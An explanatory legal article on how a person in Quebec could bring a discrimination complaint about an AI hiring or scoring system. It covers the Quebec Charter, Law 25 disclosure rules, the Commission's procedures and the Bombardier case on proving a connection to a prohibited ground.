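# Can Quebec's human rights complaint route give redress for discrimination by AI decision systems?

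## The Quebec complaint route and the AI systems it would have to deal with

In Quebec, a person who suffers discrimination by an employer, a landlord, a business or a public body can complain to the province's human rights and youth rights body, called the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse (in short, "the Commission"). The service is free. The Commission offers mediation, investigates, proposes a remedy if it finds enough evidence, and can bring the case before the Human Rights Tribunal ("the Tribunal"), a specialised court. Both institutions operate under the Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms ("the Quebec Charter"), a provincial statute that forbids discrimination.

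Legislators designed this route with human decision makers in mind, such as a manager who turns down an applicant or a landlord who will not rent to someone on social assistance. Software now plays a part in many such decisions. An AI decision system scores, ranks or sorts people to make or influence decisions about them, such as who gets an interview, a lease or a benefit. These systems are hard to address through a complaint procedure for two reasons. The person affected cannot see how the system works and may not know that it exists. The harm is also often a few points off the scores of many people, while the procedure is designed for a single flagrant refusal.

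### The Quebec Charter, the Commission and the Tribunal

The National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, adopted the Quebec Charter on 27 June 1975. Unlike the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982, which is part of the constitution and binds governments, the Quebec Charter also binds private parties, such as retailers and banks. Its first 38 sections prevail over any Quebec statute that contradicts them, unless that statute expressly provides otherwise. Carpentier and St-Laurent, legal advisers at the Commission, point this out in *Mémoire à la Commission d'accès à l'information* (2020), a brief on artificial intelligence that the Commission adopted in May 2020. They also note that public authorities increasingly rely on tools that private companies develop. A law that covered only the public or only the private sector would miss part of such a tool's development and use.

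The Quebec Charter set up the Commission (CDPDJ, from its French name) as a body independent of the government. According to its *Plan stratégique 2025-2029* (2025), the Commission not only handles discrimination complaints but also protects children's rights under the Youth Protection Act and oversees the law on equal access to employment in public bodies. In the plan, the Commission admits that its resources fall short of what the groups it protects need.

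Before 1990, the Commission had to go to the ordinary civil courts when a respondent would not make amends, and discrimination was a small part of those courts' work. That year the legislature created the Tribunal to hear such cases, with judges who have experience of human rights matters. According to *The Human Rights Tribunal*, a guide by the Quebec legal information organisation Éducaloi, the Tribunal can order compensation, sometimes with an extra sum as punishment, and can make an employer take back an employee or a landlord rent to a person he refused. It can also order measures to preserve evidence. This power matters more with software, because a vendor that retrains its model may overwrite the version that scored the complainant.

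### The stages of a complaint

Every case has to go through the Commission before it can reach the Tribunal. The CDPDJ's *Complaint or request for intervention process* sets out the steps. A technician opens a file and checks whether the Commission can deal with the matter. If it cannot, the Commission refers the person to another body, such as the housing tribunal. Otherwise, an evaluation adviser collects details from the complainant, informs the respondent (the person or organisation on the other side) and asks both whether they would try mediation. Mediation takes place only if both agree, and a signed agreement closes the case.

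If one side refuses, or the talks fail, an investigator gathers documents, recordings and testimony and writes a report for the Complaints Committee, three members of the Commission who decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the Commission closes the file, though the complainant can still sue in the civil courts at her own expense. If the evidence is sufficient, the Committee can propose corrective measures to the respondent and set a deadline. These might include paying the complainant, giving her back her job, or holding a workshop on discrimination for the staff. The Committee can't order these measures itself; an order has to come from the Tribunal.

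If the respondent ignores the corrective measures, the Commission can take the case to the Tribunal, but it may decline to do so even when it finds the case well supported. It may decline, for example, when the dispute raises no complex question of fact or law. The Commission then sends both sides a letter with the supporting evidence it has gathered, and the complainant has 90 days from the notice to go to the Tribunal by herself and at her own expense. Éducaloi describes a service, run with Justice Pro Bono, in which a volunteer lawyer helps some complainants prepare and file the claim.

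A case about an AI decision system would probably do better than most at this point, because such cases almost always raise hard questions of fact. The Commission also states in its strategic plan that it wants to take part in public-interest litigation that could develop the law on emerging issues. But complex cases are expensive, and the Commission still decides whether to pay for them.

### What counts as discrimination

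Section 10 of the Quebec Charter gives everyone the right to exercise their rights and freedoms in full equality, without distinction, exclusion or preference on fourteen prohibited grounds:

- race, colour, and ethnic or national origin
- sex, gender identity or expression, pregnancy, and sexual orientation
- civil status and age (except, for age, as the law provides)
- religion, political convictions and language
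- social condition, which refers roughly to a person's standing through income, occupation or education
- disability, or the use of a means to palliate it

Section 10 covers only the grounds it lists, so a tool that marks down applicants for long gaps between jobs does not breach it merely because the rule is crude. The matter falls within the Commission's remit if the gaps are associated with a listed ground, such as pregnancy or disability.

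Section 10 protects equality only in relation to other rights in the Quebec Charter. A complainant has to prove a distinction, its link to a ground, and its damage to one of those rights. Other sections cover particular cases. Section 16 forbids discrimination in hiring, section 12 forbids the discriminatory refusal of a contract for goods or services ordinarily offered to the public, and section 15 forbids the discriminatory refusal of access to public places. Many of the uses of AI decision systems that worry people, in recruitment, lending and renting, fall under one of these sections.

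Discrimination is direct when a decision maker treats someone differently because of a prohibited ground, as a program would if it took age as an input and subtracted points for it. Indirect discrimination can occur without such an input, when a rule that looks neutral and applies to everyone harms people in connection with a prohibited ground. For example, an employer that requires every applicant to be free on Saturdays excludes observant Jews, even if the rule doesn't mention religion.

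Systemic discrimination is disadvantage to a group that results from several practices acting together. For example, a company might recruit through people its staff know, use software that favours applicants whose careers resemble those of current employees, and promote people its managers already know. Each practice may look harmless on its own. Carpentier and St-Laurent call systemic discrimination particularly pernicious for this reason, since only the combined effect supports a finding of discrimination.

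Discrimination does not have to be intentional. In *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada described it as a distinction, intentional or not, that is based on personal characteristics and burdens an individual or group, or restricts their access to opportunities open to others. In a 1987 case about the railway company CN, the same court had treated harmful effects on certain groups as an indication that the practices behind them may be discriminatory. The lack of an intent requirement is probably the most helpful part of the law for complaints about AI decision systems. If liability depended on malice, most of these complaints would fail, because a model has no motives and the people who built it usually meant no harm.

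### An invented applicant, and how a model could mark her down

In a fictional case, Mireille, a Black woman in Montreal, applies to a retailer to be an assistant shop manager. She has done similar work for years, some of it before she came to Canada. She uploads her CV on the company's website and a few days later receives a polite email saying the company has decided to go ahead with other candidates.

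No one at the retailer has read Mireille's CV. The retailer uses a CV-scoring tool that gives every application a score, and the recruiter opens only those with the highest scores, which did not include hers. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, and the software company that sold it the tool is the vendor. Mireille does not know that the tool exists and has never heard of the vendor. The recruiter knows about the tool but could not explain why one CV scores higher than another, though the vendor might be able to.

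The tool can put her at a disadvantage even though the application form did not ask for her race or origin. Suppose the vendor started with old applications, each with a record of whether the applicant got an interview. A training program searches for the combination of features that best reproduces those outcomes and gives each feature a weight. Suppose also that the recruiters who handled those applications passed over Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar experience, and that the vendor deletes names, photographs and everything else that states a person's race.

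Deleting race from the model's inputs, however, leaves the old outcomes in the data. It also leaves proxies, which are features that correlate with race, such as a postal code, a diploma from Port-au-Prince or voluntary work for a Haitian community association. Past applicants with those features got fewer interviews, so the model fits the past data better when it gives such features a lower weight, and the next applicant who has them loses points. Deleting race also means that anyone who inspects the list of inputs will find nothing to object to.

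Carpentier and St-Laurent cite a 2018 Reuters story about a system Amazon used to filter job applications. Although no one had set out to exclude women, the system reportedly gave them lower scores because its results reproduced the gender inequality already present in the jobs concerned.

Bias can come from sources other than a skewed record of past decisions. The data may include too few people from a group to produce reliable scores for them, or someone may have labelled the examples wrongly. Designers' blind spots can affect their choice of sample and variables, and the small number of women and racialised people in the technology sector may make this worse, according to the brief. Prejudice can also affect how people use the system, and a model may amplify an existing bias as well as copy it. Carpentier and St-Laurent point to discriminatory results against racialised people in facial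 recognition, access to health care and the prediction of reoffending. They also cite Virginia Eubanks's study of a program that estimates the risk of child maltreatment and burdens poor families, which in Quebec would raise the ground of social condition.

Mireille's complaint would most naturally allege indirect discrimination in hiring on the ground of race, colour or ethnic origin. Sex may matter too, though its effect is easy to miss. A tool can give women the same average score as men, and Black applicants the same average score as white applicants, and still mark down Black women, if higher scores for Black men and white women make up the difference. Such a case needs an intersectional approach, which looks at grounds in combination and which the CDPDJ favours in its strategic plan.

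### The Commission's position on AI

The Commission wrote its 2020 brief for a consultation by the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator. The brief's central claim is that the Quebec Charter already applies to the use of AI systems, so people can complain without waiting for an AI statute. Carpentier and St-Laurent reasoned that the Quebec Charter binds both public and private parties and takes precedence over other laws. Because discrimination need not be intentional, they also concluded that an AI system has to be assessed by the actual results of its use as well as by its purposes. In the Commission's view, infringing a protected right could be justified only if the technology does its job without an unacceptable number of errors. Mireille's retailer could have trouble meeting that test if all it knows about the tool is what the vendor's salesman told it.

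The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023), which advises on innovation policy, took the same position three years later. It wrote that AI is subject to existing law, and it counted the Quebec Charter among the general norms that apply. Neither the commission's opinion nor the council's is a ruling, but their reading is hard to fault, because section 10 depends on how a distinction affects a person and does not specify how the distinction must be made.

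The Commission thought it useful to adapt the law somewhat, provided that new rules were technologically neutral, so that a company could not exempt itself by changing a technical detail. It warned that closed algorithms could compromise the right to information. It also recommended putting all fourteen grounds of discrimination on a list of information that organisations may not use for profiling. That proposal seems weaker than the rest of the brief, because such a ban would catch direct discrimination but not discrimination through proxies such as postal codes. Read strictly, it might even hinder a vendor that wanted to use data on race to check whether its tool disadvantages anyone.

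More detailed guidance has come slowly. The CDPDJ launched a guide on respect for human rights in artificial intelligence on 9 June 2025. Its strategic plan, adopted the same week, calls for an analysis of benefits and risks by the end of March 2026, recommendations by March 2027 and an official position by March 2028, almost eight years after the brief. The Minister of Labour released a guide to AI in the workplace on 12 June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Lavery, its first principle is respect for rights and freedoms. The guide is meant to inform discussions and help organisations recognise the issues, so Mireille could quote it to the retailer but would still have to base her complaint on the Quebec Charter.

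### The Quebec Charter and the Commission in late 2026

In October 2025 the Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ) government tabled Bill 1, a proposed constitution for Quebec, and for some months it looked as if the Quebec Charter might change. In a statement on 27 November, the Commission called the bill a major setback for the rights and freedoms that the Charter protects.

Bill 1 did not pass, so it changed neither the Quebec Charter nor the Commission. Premier François Legault resigned in April 2026, and the Assembly did not open a new session under Christine Fréchette until 5 May (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*, 2026). On 11 June the justice minister, Simon Jolin-Barrette, gave up the bill after failing to persuade the opposition parties to let it pass before the session ended (98.5, *Le projet de constitution de la CAQ meurt dans l'œuf*, 2026). The CAQ was then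 wiped out in the election of 5 October (Pratka, *Plamondon wins minority government, CAQ wiped from electoral map*, 2026).

The Commission had no president from September 2025 until February 2026, after Philippe-André Tessier left for a senior post in the Justice department. The Assembly then approved Nadine Koussa, a lawyer, by 90 votes to 28. Fleury (2026) reports in *Une nomination qui fait jaser* that the Liberals objected to the lack of a public competition, while Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, objected because it considered some of Koussa's positions on fundamental rights contrary to the Commission's.

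Koussa headed the commission for less than eight months. On 6 October 2026, the newly elected Parti Québécois announced that she would become chief of staff to the incoming premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon. Vernier (2026), in *De la Commission des droits au cabinet de PSPP*, reported that Stéphanie Gareau, the vice-president in charge of youth matters, had taken over in the interim. Koussa's move directly to the premier's office is a little awkward because the commission is independent and also receives complaints against the government.

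A permanent successor needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly. According to Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in* (2026), the Parti Québécois won 59 seats, five short of a bare majority, so it cannot fill the post without votes from other parties. The Commission's recommendations on AI are due on 31 March 2027, whoever holds the post by then.

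## Learning that an algorithm decided, and getting a complaint accepted

Mireille can complain only if she suspects discrimination, and nothing in the retailer's email would lead her to suspect it. When a person turns someone away, there are often clues, such as a remark about an accent, or a landlord who says at noon that the flat is taken and offers it to a friend at two. A scoring tool produces no remarks, Mireille never meets the people who scored higher, and the email doesn't mention a score.

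A rejection is weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose the recruiter opens the applications of 10 in every 100 well-qualified white applicants but only 7 in every 100 equally qualified Black applicants. This seriously disadvantages Black applicants, cutting their chances by almost a third. Yet 90 of the 100 white applicants and 93 of the 100 Black applicants would get the same rejection email, so an individual applicant could hardly tell a biased tool from a fair one. Mireille knows only her own result, and she would need those of many other applicants to notice the gap.

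The application form doesn't help either, because a lawful form contains no question that might make an applicant suspicious. Section 18.1 of Quebec's *Charte des droits et libertés de la personne* (1975; official French text on Légis Québec) bars employers from asking about prohibited grounds of discrimination on a form or in an interview. There are exceptions, for instance when the answer bears on a real requirement of the job or on an equal-access programme.

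Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, told the labour ministry in a 2025 brief, *L'IA au travail*, that employers use or could use AI to rate candidates, sort applications, judge people in video interviews, and decide whom to hire and at what salary. It warned that employees and applicants who know too little about such systems may find it hard to exercise their rights. A low number of complaints about algorithms would therefore be poor evidence that the algorithms are fair.

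### What an organisation has to disclose

Quebec privacy law gives people a way to find out that an algorithm made a decision about them, at least in some cases. A 2021 reform, commonly known as Law 25, placed the same disclosure duty on companies and public bodies. The duty is in section 12.1 of the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) ("the private-sector Act") for companies, and in section 65.2 of the access to information Act (1982) for public bodies. Both statutes are on Légis Québec.

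An organisation that uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing of such information" must tell the person so, no later than when it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision, and that she has a right to have the information corrected. It must also give her a chance to submit observations to a staff member in a position to review the decision.

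Law 25 treats a simple fixed rule in the same way as a system that learns from data. RCGT's *Law 25*, a guide by a consulting firm, gives the example of a program that excludes every CV with fewer than a set number of years of experience in a sector.

The deadline for the notice depends on when the organisation announces its decision, and some employers never answer the people they reject. A silent employer could argue that the notice never became due. That argument seems weak, since the duty to inform exists apart from the deadline, but an applicant who has heard nothing would struggle to dispute it.

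If the retailer's email had contained the notice and Mireille had asked for the rest of the information, the retailer might have named relevant experience, education and distance from the shop as the principal factors. She would not have learned that the model gives less weight to a diploma from Port-au-Prince, and section 12.1 does not oblige the retailer to compare her with anyone. The list of personal information could be more useful, because it might show that the tool had used her postal code and her voluntary work, neither of which has much to do with running a shop. The right to correction helps an applicant whose employment dates the tool misread, but Mireille's file is accurate.

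Human review is also limited, because section 12.1 does not require the reviewer to make a new decision, give reasons for keeping the original one or answer by a set date. A reviewer who sees the low score may simply defer to it.

The Gouvernement du Québec's information sheet for public bodies, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, gives 22 September 2023 as the date section 65.2 took effect. According to the sheet, a ministry that refuses someone a grant by algorithm should give her what she needs to reach the employee who can review the refusal, such as contact details. The sheet also recommends, but does not require, analysing the algorithm's impact to avoid bias.

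Mireille might conceivably learn about the tool earlier, when she fills in the form. Under section 8 of the private-sector Act, a company that collects personal information must state its purposes and say who else needs to receive the information, though it can give a category such as "service providers" instead of a name. Section 8.1 looks more promising because it requires a company to tell people before it collects their information with technology that can profile them. Profiling includes assessing someone's work performance, interests or behaviour, and the Commission d'accès à l'information expects profiling functions to be common in workplace AI.

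An application portal that feeds a CV-scoring tool arguably falls under section 8.1, although the retailer could reply that the portal only collects information and a separate program does the profiling. Even if the section applies, the retailer does not have to explain how it will analyse the information or how reliable the system is. The regulator considers this one of the limits of the current law.

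### When a recruiter glances at the ranking

Most of this depends on the word "exclusively", which neither statute defines. In the government's sheet, a decision is exclusively automated if no human intervention has any real effect on it. One of its examples of a decision that affects someone is the rejection of a job application. The law firm Torys (2022) described exclusively automated processes as having no human input on the outcome. RCGT considers a decision no longer exclusively automated if a person intervenes significantly. These readings are similar, but none is a ruling.

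On the government's reading, a recruiter who glances at the ranking and clicks "reject" for everyone below the twentieth name has not really intervened, so the applicants should still get their notice. If the recruiter reads every CV alongside its score and sometimes overrules the score, section 12.1 does not apply. A recruiter who opens each file for ten seconds and never departs from the ranking is harder to classify. Applicants would need to know how often the recruiter's choices differ from the tool's to tell whether the recruiter has any real effect, and they do not have those records.

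Mireille's recruiter opened only the files at the top. The retailer could say that a person did the hiring, since the recruiter decided how far down the list to read and could have opened any file. But no one exercised judgment about Mireille. If the relevant decision is the refusal to consider her, and not the choice of who got the job, it looks fully automated. The law is also unclear on this point. The Commission d'accès à l'information notes that the provisions contain no criterion for how significant an act must be to count as a decision.

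She could argue from European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, also deals with automated decisions. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score can itself be the decision if a third party draws strongly on it when entering into or ending a contract. The data protection site Legiscope, which summarises the judgment, warns against treating every use of scoring this way. According to the legal scholar De Cooman, the controversies over Article 22 include what counts as a decision in multi-stage profiling and what effect human control has. A Quebec court could find the European court's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

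In a 2025 brief, the privacy regulator objects that the Quebec provisions are too narrow because they leave out partly automated decisions and require people to ask for an explanation. It also warns of automation bias, where someone trusts a system too much and approves its proposal without studying the whole analysis. The regulator wants organisations to disclose any use of AI in their privacy policies, including the names of systems and vendors. It also wants employers to announce partly automated decisions as soon as they confirm they will use them. These are recommendations to a ministry, so organisations do not have to follow them for now.

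The present rule gives employers an incentive to add token human involvement. A retailer that has someone skim the bottom of the ranking may change no outcome, but it can then argue that it owes no one a notice. On 29 April 2026, Quebec's labour advisory committee recommended preserving the essential role of human judgment in automated decision-making, according to Lavery. If employers take that advice, applicants may well get better decisions, but fewer of them will have a right to be told about the software.

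Mireille can try to get round the problem by requesting her personal information, which she has a right to access, with some restrictions, whether or not a machine decided anything. A score attached to her name should count, since the private-sector Act defines personal information as any information that relates to a person and allows someone to identify them. Even a refusal could help. If the retailer replies that section 12.1 does not apply because a recruiter chose from the ranking, she will know that there was a ranking.

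She should ask soon. Under section 11, the retailer must keep the information it used for the decision for at least a year, but she has longer than that to complain, so the retailer might lawfully delete the information while a complaint is still possible. The section covers only the information about her, not the version of the model that scored it.

### What the Commission needs before it opens a file

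The threshold for filing a complaint is low. Under section 74 of the Quebec Charter, anyone who believes they are a victim of discrimination can complain in writing, alone or with others in a similar situation. On its page *File a complaint of discrimination or harassment*, the CDPDJ asks for a description of the facts, the important dates and the names of any witnesses. Its staff must help draft the complaint if the person asks.

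Mireille does not have to explain how the model works, but she does need some facts. The CDPDJ says in *When can the Commission refuse to process a complaint?* that it may reject a complaint as frivolous if, for example, the complaint doesn't say what happened. She can give the dates of her application and rejection, describe her experience, attach whatever the retailer told her about the tool, and explain why she thinks its inputs are connected with her race or origin. That falls well short of proof, but it gives the Commission a situation to look into.

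The complaint must also concern a prohibited ground and a situation that the Quebec Charter covers. Under section 71, the Commission investigates what "appears" to it to be discrimination within the meaning of sections 10 to 19 (English wording reproduced in CAIJ's *Charte des droits et libertés de la personne*, 1975). Section 16 covers Mireille's application, section 12 covers a tenant-screening tool or a lending model, and section 15 covers a shop's facial recognition system that wrongly keeps a customer out. A person who loses a public benefit could combine section 10 with section 45, which covers financial assistance provided for by law.

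Insurance is a partial exception. Under section 20.1, an insurer may distinguish by age, sex or civil status if doing so is legitimate and actuarial data show that the characteristic is a risk factor. It may also use a person's health as a risk factor. An insurer could therefore invoke this section against a complaint that its pricing model charges young men more, but not against a complaint about race.

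The complainant may also have a claim against the vendor. Section 16 begins with "Nul ne peut" ("no one may"), so its wording is not limited to employers. Section 18 forbids employment agencies to discriminate when they receive, classify or process job applications. A vendor that hosts the application portal and ranks the candidates does much the same work, though it could argue that selling software does not make it an employment agency.

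The time limits suit visible discrimination better than hidden discrimination. The CDPDJ's *Frequently asked questions* give a limit of three years after the incident, or six months if the complaint concerns a municipality or the police. Section 77 of the Quebec Charter also gives the Commission discretion to refuse a complaint filed more than two years after the last relevant fact.

These periods run from the event, even if the victim finds out later. But for exploitation of elderly or disabled people, the Commission counts three years from when someone becomes aware of the situation. If a journalist exposed the retailer's tool 26 months after Mireille's rejection, the Commission could accept or refuse her complaint. At 37 months, she would be past its stated limit. A person whom a city's algorithm rated poorly has only six months, which could easily pass before she hears of the algorithm.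 Once someone files a complaint, section 76 suspends the time limit for a civil suit over the same facts while the Commission handles it.

A complainant also needs a sufficient interest, meaning that the discrimination must affect her personally. Someone who sees a discriminatory job offer but does not intend to apply lacks one, in an example the CDPDJ gives. With algorithms, the people most likely to detect a bias are often not its victims. A researcher who sends a hundred invented CVs through the retailer's portal would probably lack a sufficient interest, and so would a recruiter who notices that the tool keeps ranking applicants with Haitian names low. They could report what they know, since the Commission can investigate on its own initiative, but they could not require it to process a complaint. The Commission does accept complaints from some indirect victims, such as a tenant rejected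 by a landlord because of a visiting parent's disability. The same reasoning should cover someone whom a tool marks down because of a relative's characteristics.

An organisation that defends rights or works for the welfare of a group can complain on a victim's behalf, but section 74 requires the victim's written consent, except in cases of exploitation. A Haitian community association that suspected the retailer's tool of discriminating would therefore have to find at least one rejected applicant willing to give written consent, and that applicant may not know she has grounds to complain.

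The order in which Mireille uses her remedies also matters, because section 77 allows the Commission to refuse a complaint if the victim has already pursued another remedy for the same facts. She might first report the missing notice to the privacy regulator, which can order companies to comply and fine them. This should not block her complaint to the Commission, because a missing notice and a discriminatory refusal are different wrongs, but the retailer might argue that the facts overlap. Asking the retailer for an explanation does not carry this risk.

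### Federal institutions and vendors outside Quebec

The CDPDJ can't take complaints about some of the best-known uses of scoring, because section 55 limits the Quebec Charter to matters within Quebec's legislative power. It sends complaints to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which works under a federal statute, when they concern banks, airlines, telephone and internet providers, broadcasters, the federal public service, or companies that carry passengers or goods across the Quebec border. If a bank refuses Mireille a loan based on its model's output, she has to complain to the federal commission. If a credit union refused her using an identical model, she could complain to the CDPDJ, because credit unions come under provincial law.

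The complaint route may be more limited for unionised employees because, according to the CDPDJ, only a grievance arbitrator can interpret or enforce rights under a collective agreement. A cashier who objects to the retailer's scheduling algorithm may have to go through her union, but Mireille, as an outside applicant, does not.

The Commission only takes cases of discrimination that happened in Quebec, but the person complaining can live elsewhere. Mireille applied from Montreal for a job in Montreal, and the retailer refused her there, so a complaint against the retailer should pass this test even if a computer in Virginia produced the score. A complaint against a foreign vendor is less certain to pass, because the vendor could say that it built and ran its model elsewhere and that the retailer made the decision. If Mireille had applied for a job in a Toronto shop, the refusal would probably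 count as an event outside Quebec, although she lives in Montreal.

The retailer cannot avoid its privacy duties by sending the data abroad. The private-sector Act applies whether a company keeps personal information itself or through a third party, and section 8 requires the company to tell applicants if their information could leave Quebec. The vendor may also have duties, because the Act typically applies to companies that operate in Quebec or whose automated decisions involve Quebec residents' personal information, according to Torys.

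Because the retailer is under provincial jurisdiction and Mireille really wanted the job, the Commission should open a file on discrimination in hiring if she learns about the tool and files within two years. She would name the retailer as the respondent, and could add the vendor if she has found out who it is.

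## Proving discrimination by an algorithm

An open file proves nothing against the retailer. If the case goes to the Tribunal, either the Commission or Mireille, whichever brings it, must prove that the tool discriminated. The leading decision on what they must prove is *Bombardier* (2015), which concerned a company that acted on another organisation's decision without knowing the reasons for it.

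### What each side has to prove

The official summary of *Bombardier*, in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2015), sets out a test in two steps. The complainant goes first and has to prove three elements:

- a distinction, exclusion or preference
- a connection between that difference in treatment and a prohibited ground
- an effect on her full and equal exercise of a right or freedom that the Quebec Charter guarantees

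If she proves all three, she has established prima facie discrimination, and the respondent loses unless it can justify what it did.

A distinction is rarely hard to prove, because the complainant only has to show that a decision or practice affects her differently from other people to whom it may apply. The recruiter opened other applicants' files but not Mireille's. The retailer may answer that the tool applied the same weights to everyone, but in a case of indirect discrimination the difference lies in the effect of those weights.

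The effect on a protected right isn't hard to prove in a hiring case either, because section 16 covers hiring. In *Bombardier*, the Commission relied on the right to services ordinarily offered to the public and the right to dignity and reputation. A complaint about a model that chooses a website's greeting would probably fail on this element, even if the greeting varied by sex.

The main difficulty is proving the connection between the prohibited ground and the decision. The ground has to be a factor in the decision, though it need not be the only one. The Quebec Court of Appeal had required a "causal connection", but the Supreme Court rejected that term. *Supreme Court of Canada Releases Significant Decision on Proving Discrimination* (Pieters, 2015) quotes the judges' explanation that causation in Quebec civil law means a close relationship, in which the damage follows logically, directly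 and immediately from the fault. A discrimination complainant does not have to show such a close relationship. This helps Mireille, since a model may combine dozens of inputs, only a few of which relate to her origin.

Both sides must prove their facts on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, which means showing that a fact is more likely than not. The court held that "prima facie" refers only to the first step and does not lower this standard. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the complainant loses on the connection and the respondent loses on the justification. The respondent can offer a justification, attack the complainant's evidence, or do both. Some foreign laws shift part of the burden to the respondent earlier, but Quebec's does not.

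The Tribunal is fairly flexible about the form of evidence. It may admit hearsay, circumstantial evidence and presumptions, according to York University's *Establishing Discrimination in Quebec v Bombardier Inc* (2015). Cases about algorithms would depend on this flexibility, because no one at the retailer formed a reason for rejecting Mireille, so no witness could testify to one.

### Job requirements and insurance risks

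An employer's main justification is section 20 of the Quebec Charter, published on Légis Québec. Under this section, a distinction based on the aptitudes or qualities that a job requires counts as non-discriminatory. (The section also protects some distinctions by non-profit institutions, such as religious or charitable ones, which is no use to a retailer.)

Canadian courts require more than a plausible explanation of why a requirement suits a job. *Meiorin* (1999) concerned British Columbia's rule that forest firefighters run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an employer must show that it adopted such a standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary, and that the standard is reasonably necessary, meaning the employer could not accommodate the people affected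 without undue hardship. The province lost because it couldn't show that firefighters needed that level of aerobic fitness to work safely and efficiently.

Mireille's retailer would have a similar problem. The vendor trained the tool to predict which applicants past recruiters chose to interview, which is different from predicting who will run a shop well. To rely on section 20, the retailer would want a study comparing scores with later job performance. Even a good study might not justify every input. If the tool predicts performance just as well without the postal code, the retailer can hardly call that input necessary.

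Section 20.1, the exception for insurance, also covers pension and benefit plans. The official English text in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *An Act to amend the Charter of human rights and freedoms* (1996) requires a distinction to be "warranted" as well as based on actuarial data. An insurer therefore has to prove both, and a correlation found by a pricing model would not obviously meet either condition without further work.

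The exception in section 20.1 also does not cover every distinction an insurer may make when its model sets prices using hundreds of variables. If the insurer charges more in certain postal codes and the complainant proves a connection with ethnic origin, the exception does not apply.

### The pilot whom Bombardier refused to train

Javed Latif, a Canadian citizen born in Pakistan, held Canadian and American pilot's licences. In 2004 he had an offer to fly the Challenger 604, a Bombardier business jet, and needed training on it. Bombardier ran training centres in Montreal and Dallas.

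The Supreme Court of Canada registry's case summary, *Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse*, describes what happened next. Latif applied for the Dallas course under his American licence, so he had to pass a security check under the US government's Alien Flight Students Program. In April the US Department of Justice told Bombardier that it had refused him as a threat to aviation safety. Latif then asked to train in Montreal under his Canadian licence instead. Bombardier refused, saying that it had to comply with the American decision.

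No one in Canada knew why the Americans had turned Latif down. They had cleared him for earlier training, according to Goloff (2015), in *Can Adherence to a Foreign Regulatory Obligation Attract a Claim of Discrimination?*. American law bars non-citizens from seeing the reasons in such cases, which made proof "virtually impossible", according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC sets high burden of proof for racial profiling*. The ban on Latif lasted until August 2008, and in the meantime he changed jobs several times and was out of work for a while. The Americans had apparently mistaken him for someone else, according to *The Supreme Court of Canada’s Decision in CDPJD v. Bombardier*, by the law firm Langlois.

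Latif complained to the Commission, which investigated and took his case to the Tribunal, where he won on 29 November 2010. According to AHBL's *Supreme Court of Canada dismisses appeal of pilot in discrimination action*, the Tribunal relied largely on an expert who testified that the US government had profiled Muslims and people of Arab descent in many anti-terrorism programs after September 2001. The Tribunal concluded that the flight students' program was one of these. It awarded Latif over $200,000 for material losses, $25,000 for moral harm and $50,000 in punitive damages. It also ordered Bombardier to stop applying American security decisions to training under Canadian licences.

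The Court of Appeal set all this aside on 24 September 2013. It held that the Tribunal could not find discrimination by Bombardier without proof that the American decision itself rested on a prohibited ground. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed appeals by the Commission and Latif on 23 July 2015.

Latif lost even under the more generous wording of "connection". Bombardier had refused him solely because of the American decision, so evidence linking that decision to his origin would have been enough. The Supreme Court found insufficient evidence of such a link, whether direct or circumstantial. According to the law firm Osler, the expert report described a social climate of racial profiling for national security purposes, and actual profiling in certain US programs. It did not connect Latif's ethnicity with the refusal of his clearance.

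The judges would not presume that a decision against someone was discriminatory just because that person's group faced discrimination. They said such a presumption would in practice reverse the burden of proof. Even circumstantial evidence must be "tangibly related" to the disputed decision. They added that a company exposes itself to liability if it blindly follows a foreign authority's discriminatory decision.

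### How far a score resembles the American refusal

Mireille's retailer is in much the same position as Bombardier. Both turned someone away because of an outside party's answer without knowing the reasons for it, and neither seems to have wanted to discriminate. The comparison partly helps Mireille. If the score is connected with her race and the recruiter refused to open her file because of the score, the retailer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know how the vendor's model works.

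Mireille could find plenty of research on biased hiring software, and reports that Amazon's hiring system marked women down. An expert could testify that models trained on past recruitment tend to copy past prejudice. But a tribunal that followed *Bombardier* would probably treat this general evidence as social context. It would make her allegation plausible, as the expert report did for Latif's, but it would not be about the tool that scored her.

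Mireille's case differs from Latif's, however, in a way that helps her. A scoring tool can score the same CV again with one detail changed, provided that version of the tool still exists, whereas Latif could not have had the Americans rerun his security check with a different birthplace. The tool has also scored every other applicant by the same method, so their results are evidence about the process that rejected her. The company would have had a much harder case in *Bombardier* if the Commission had shown that the flight students' program refused pilots born in Pakistan several times as often as comparable pilots born elsewhere.

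The retailer also chose its vendor. It can ask for documentation and tests when it signs the contract, and it can switch suppliers, whereas Bombardier could hardly negotiate with the Department of Justice. Mireille still has to prove the same connection, but the retailer's ignorance is less excusable when it tries to justify the tool, because it could have obtained evidence and did not.

Some lawyers think *Bombardier* demands less than it first appears to. Gurmukh (2017) acknowledges that the decision can be read as setting a very high bar for circumstantial evidence, but stresses that the parties had, unusually, agreed that the American refusal was the only reason for Bombardier's. The Commission therefore had only one link to prove, and it lay inside a foreign security agency. In a case about software, the Commission could also look at how the retailer chose the tool, set the cut-off and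 used the ranking. Gurmukh also notes that expert and other circumstantial evidence may establish a prima facie case even without testimony from the people affected.

The argument is weaker if the vendor has retrained the model since the refusal or customised it for each client, because results from elsewhere are then weak evidence about this retailer. The retailer may also deny that it based the refusal on the score. These are disputes about records, which the Commission is responsible for obtaining during the investigation.

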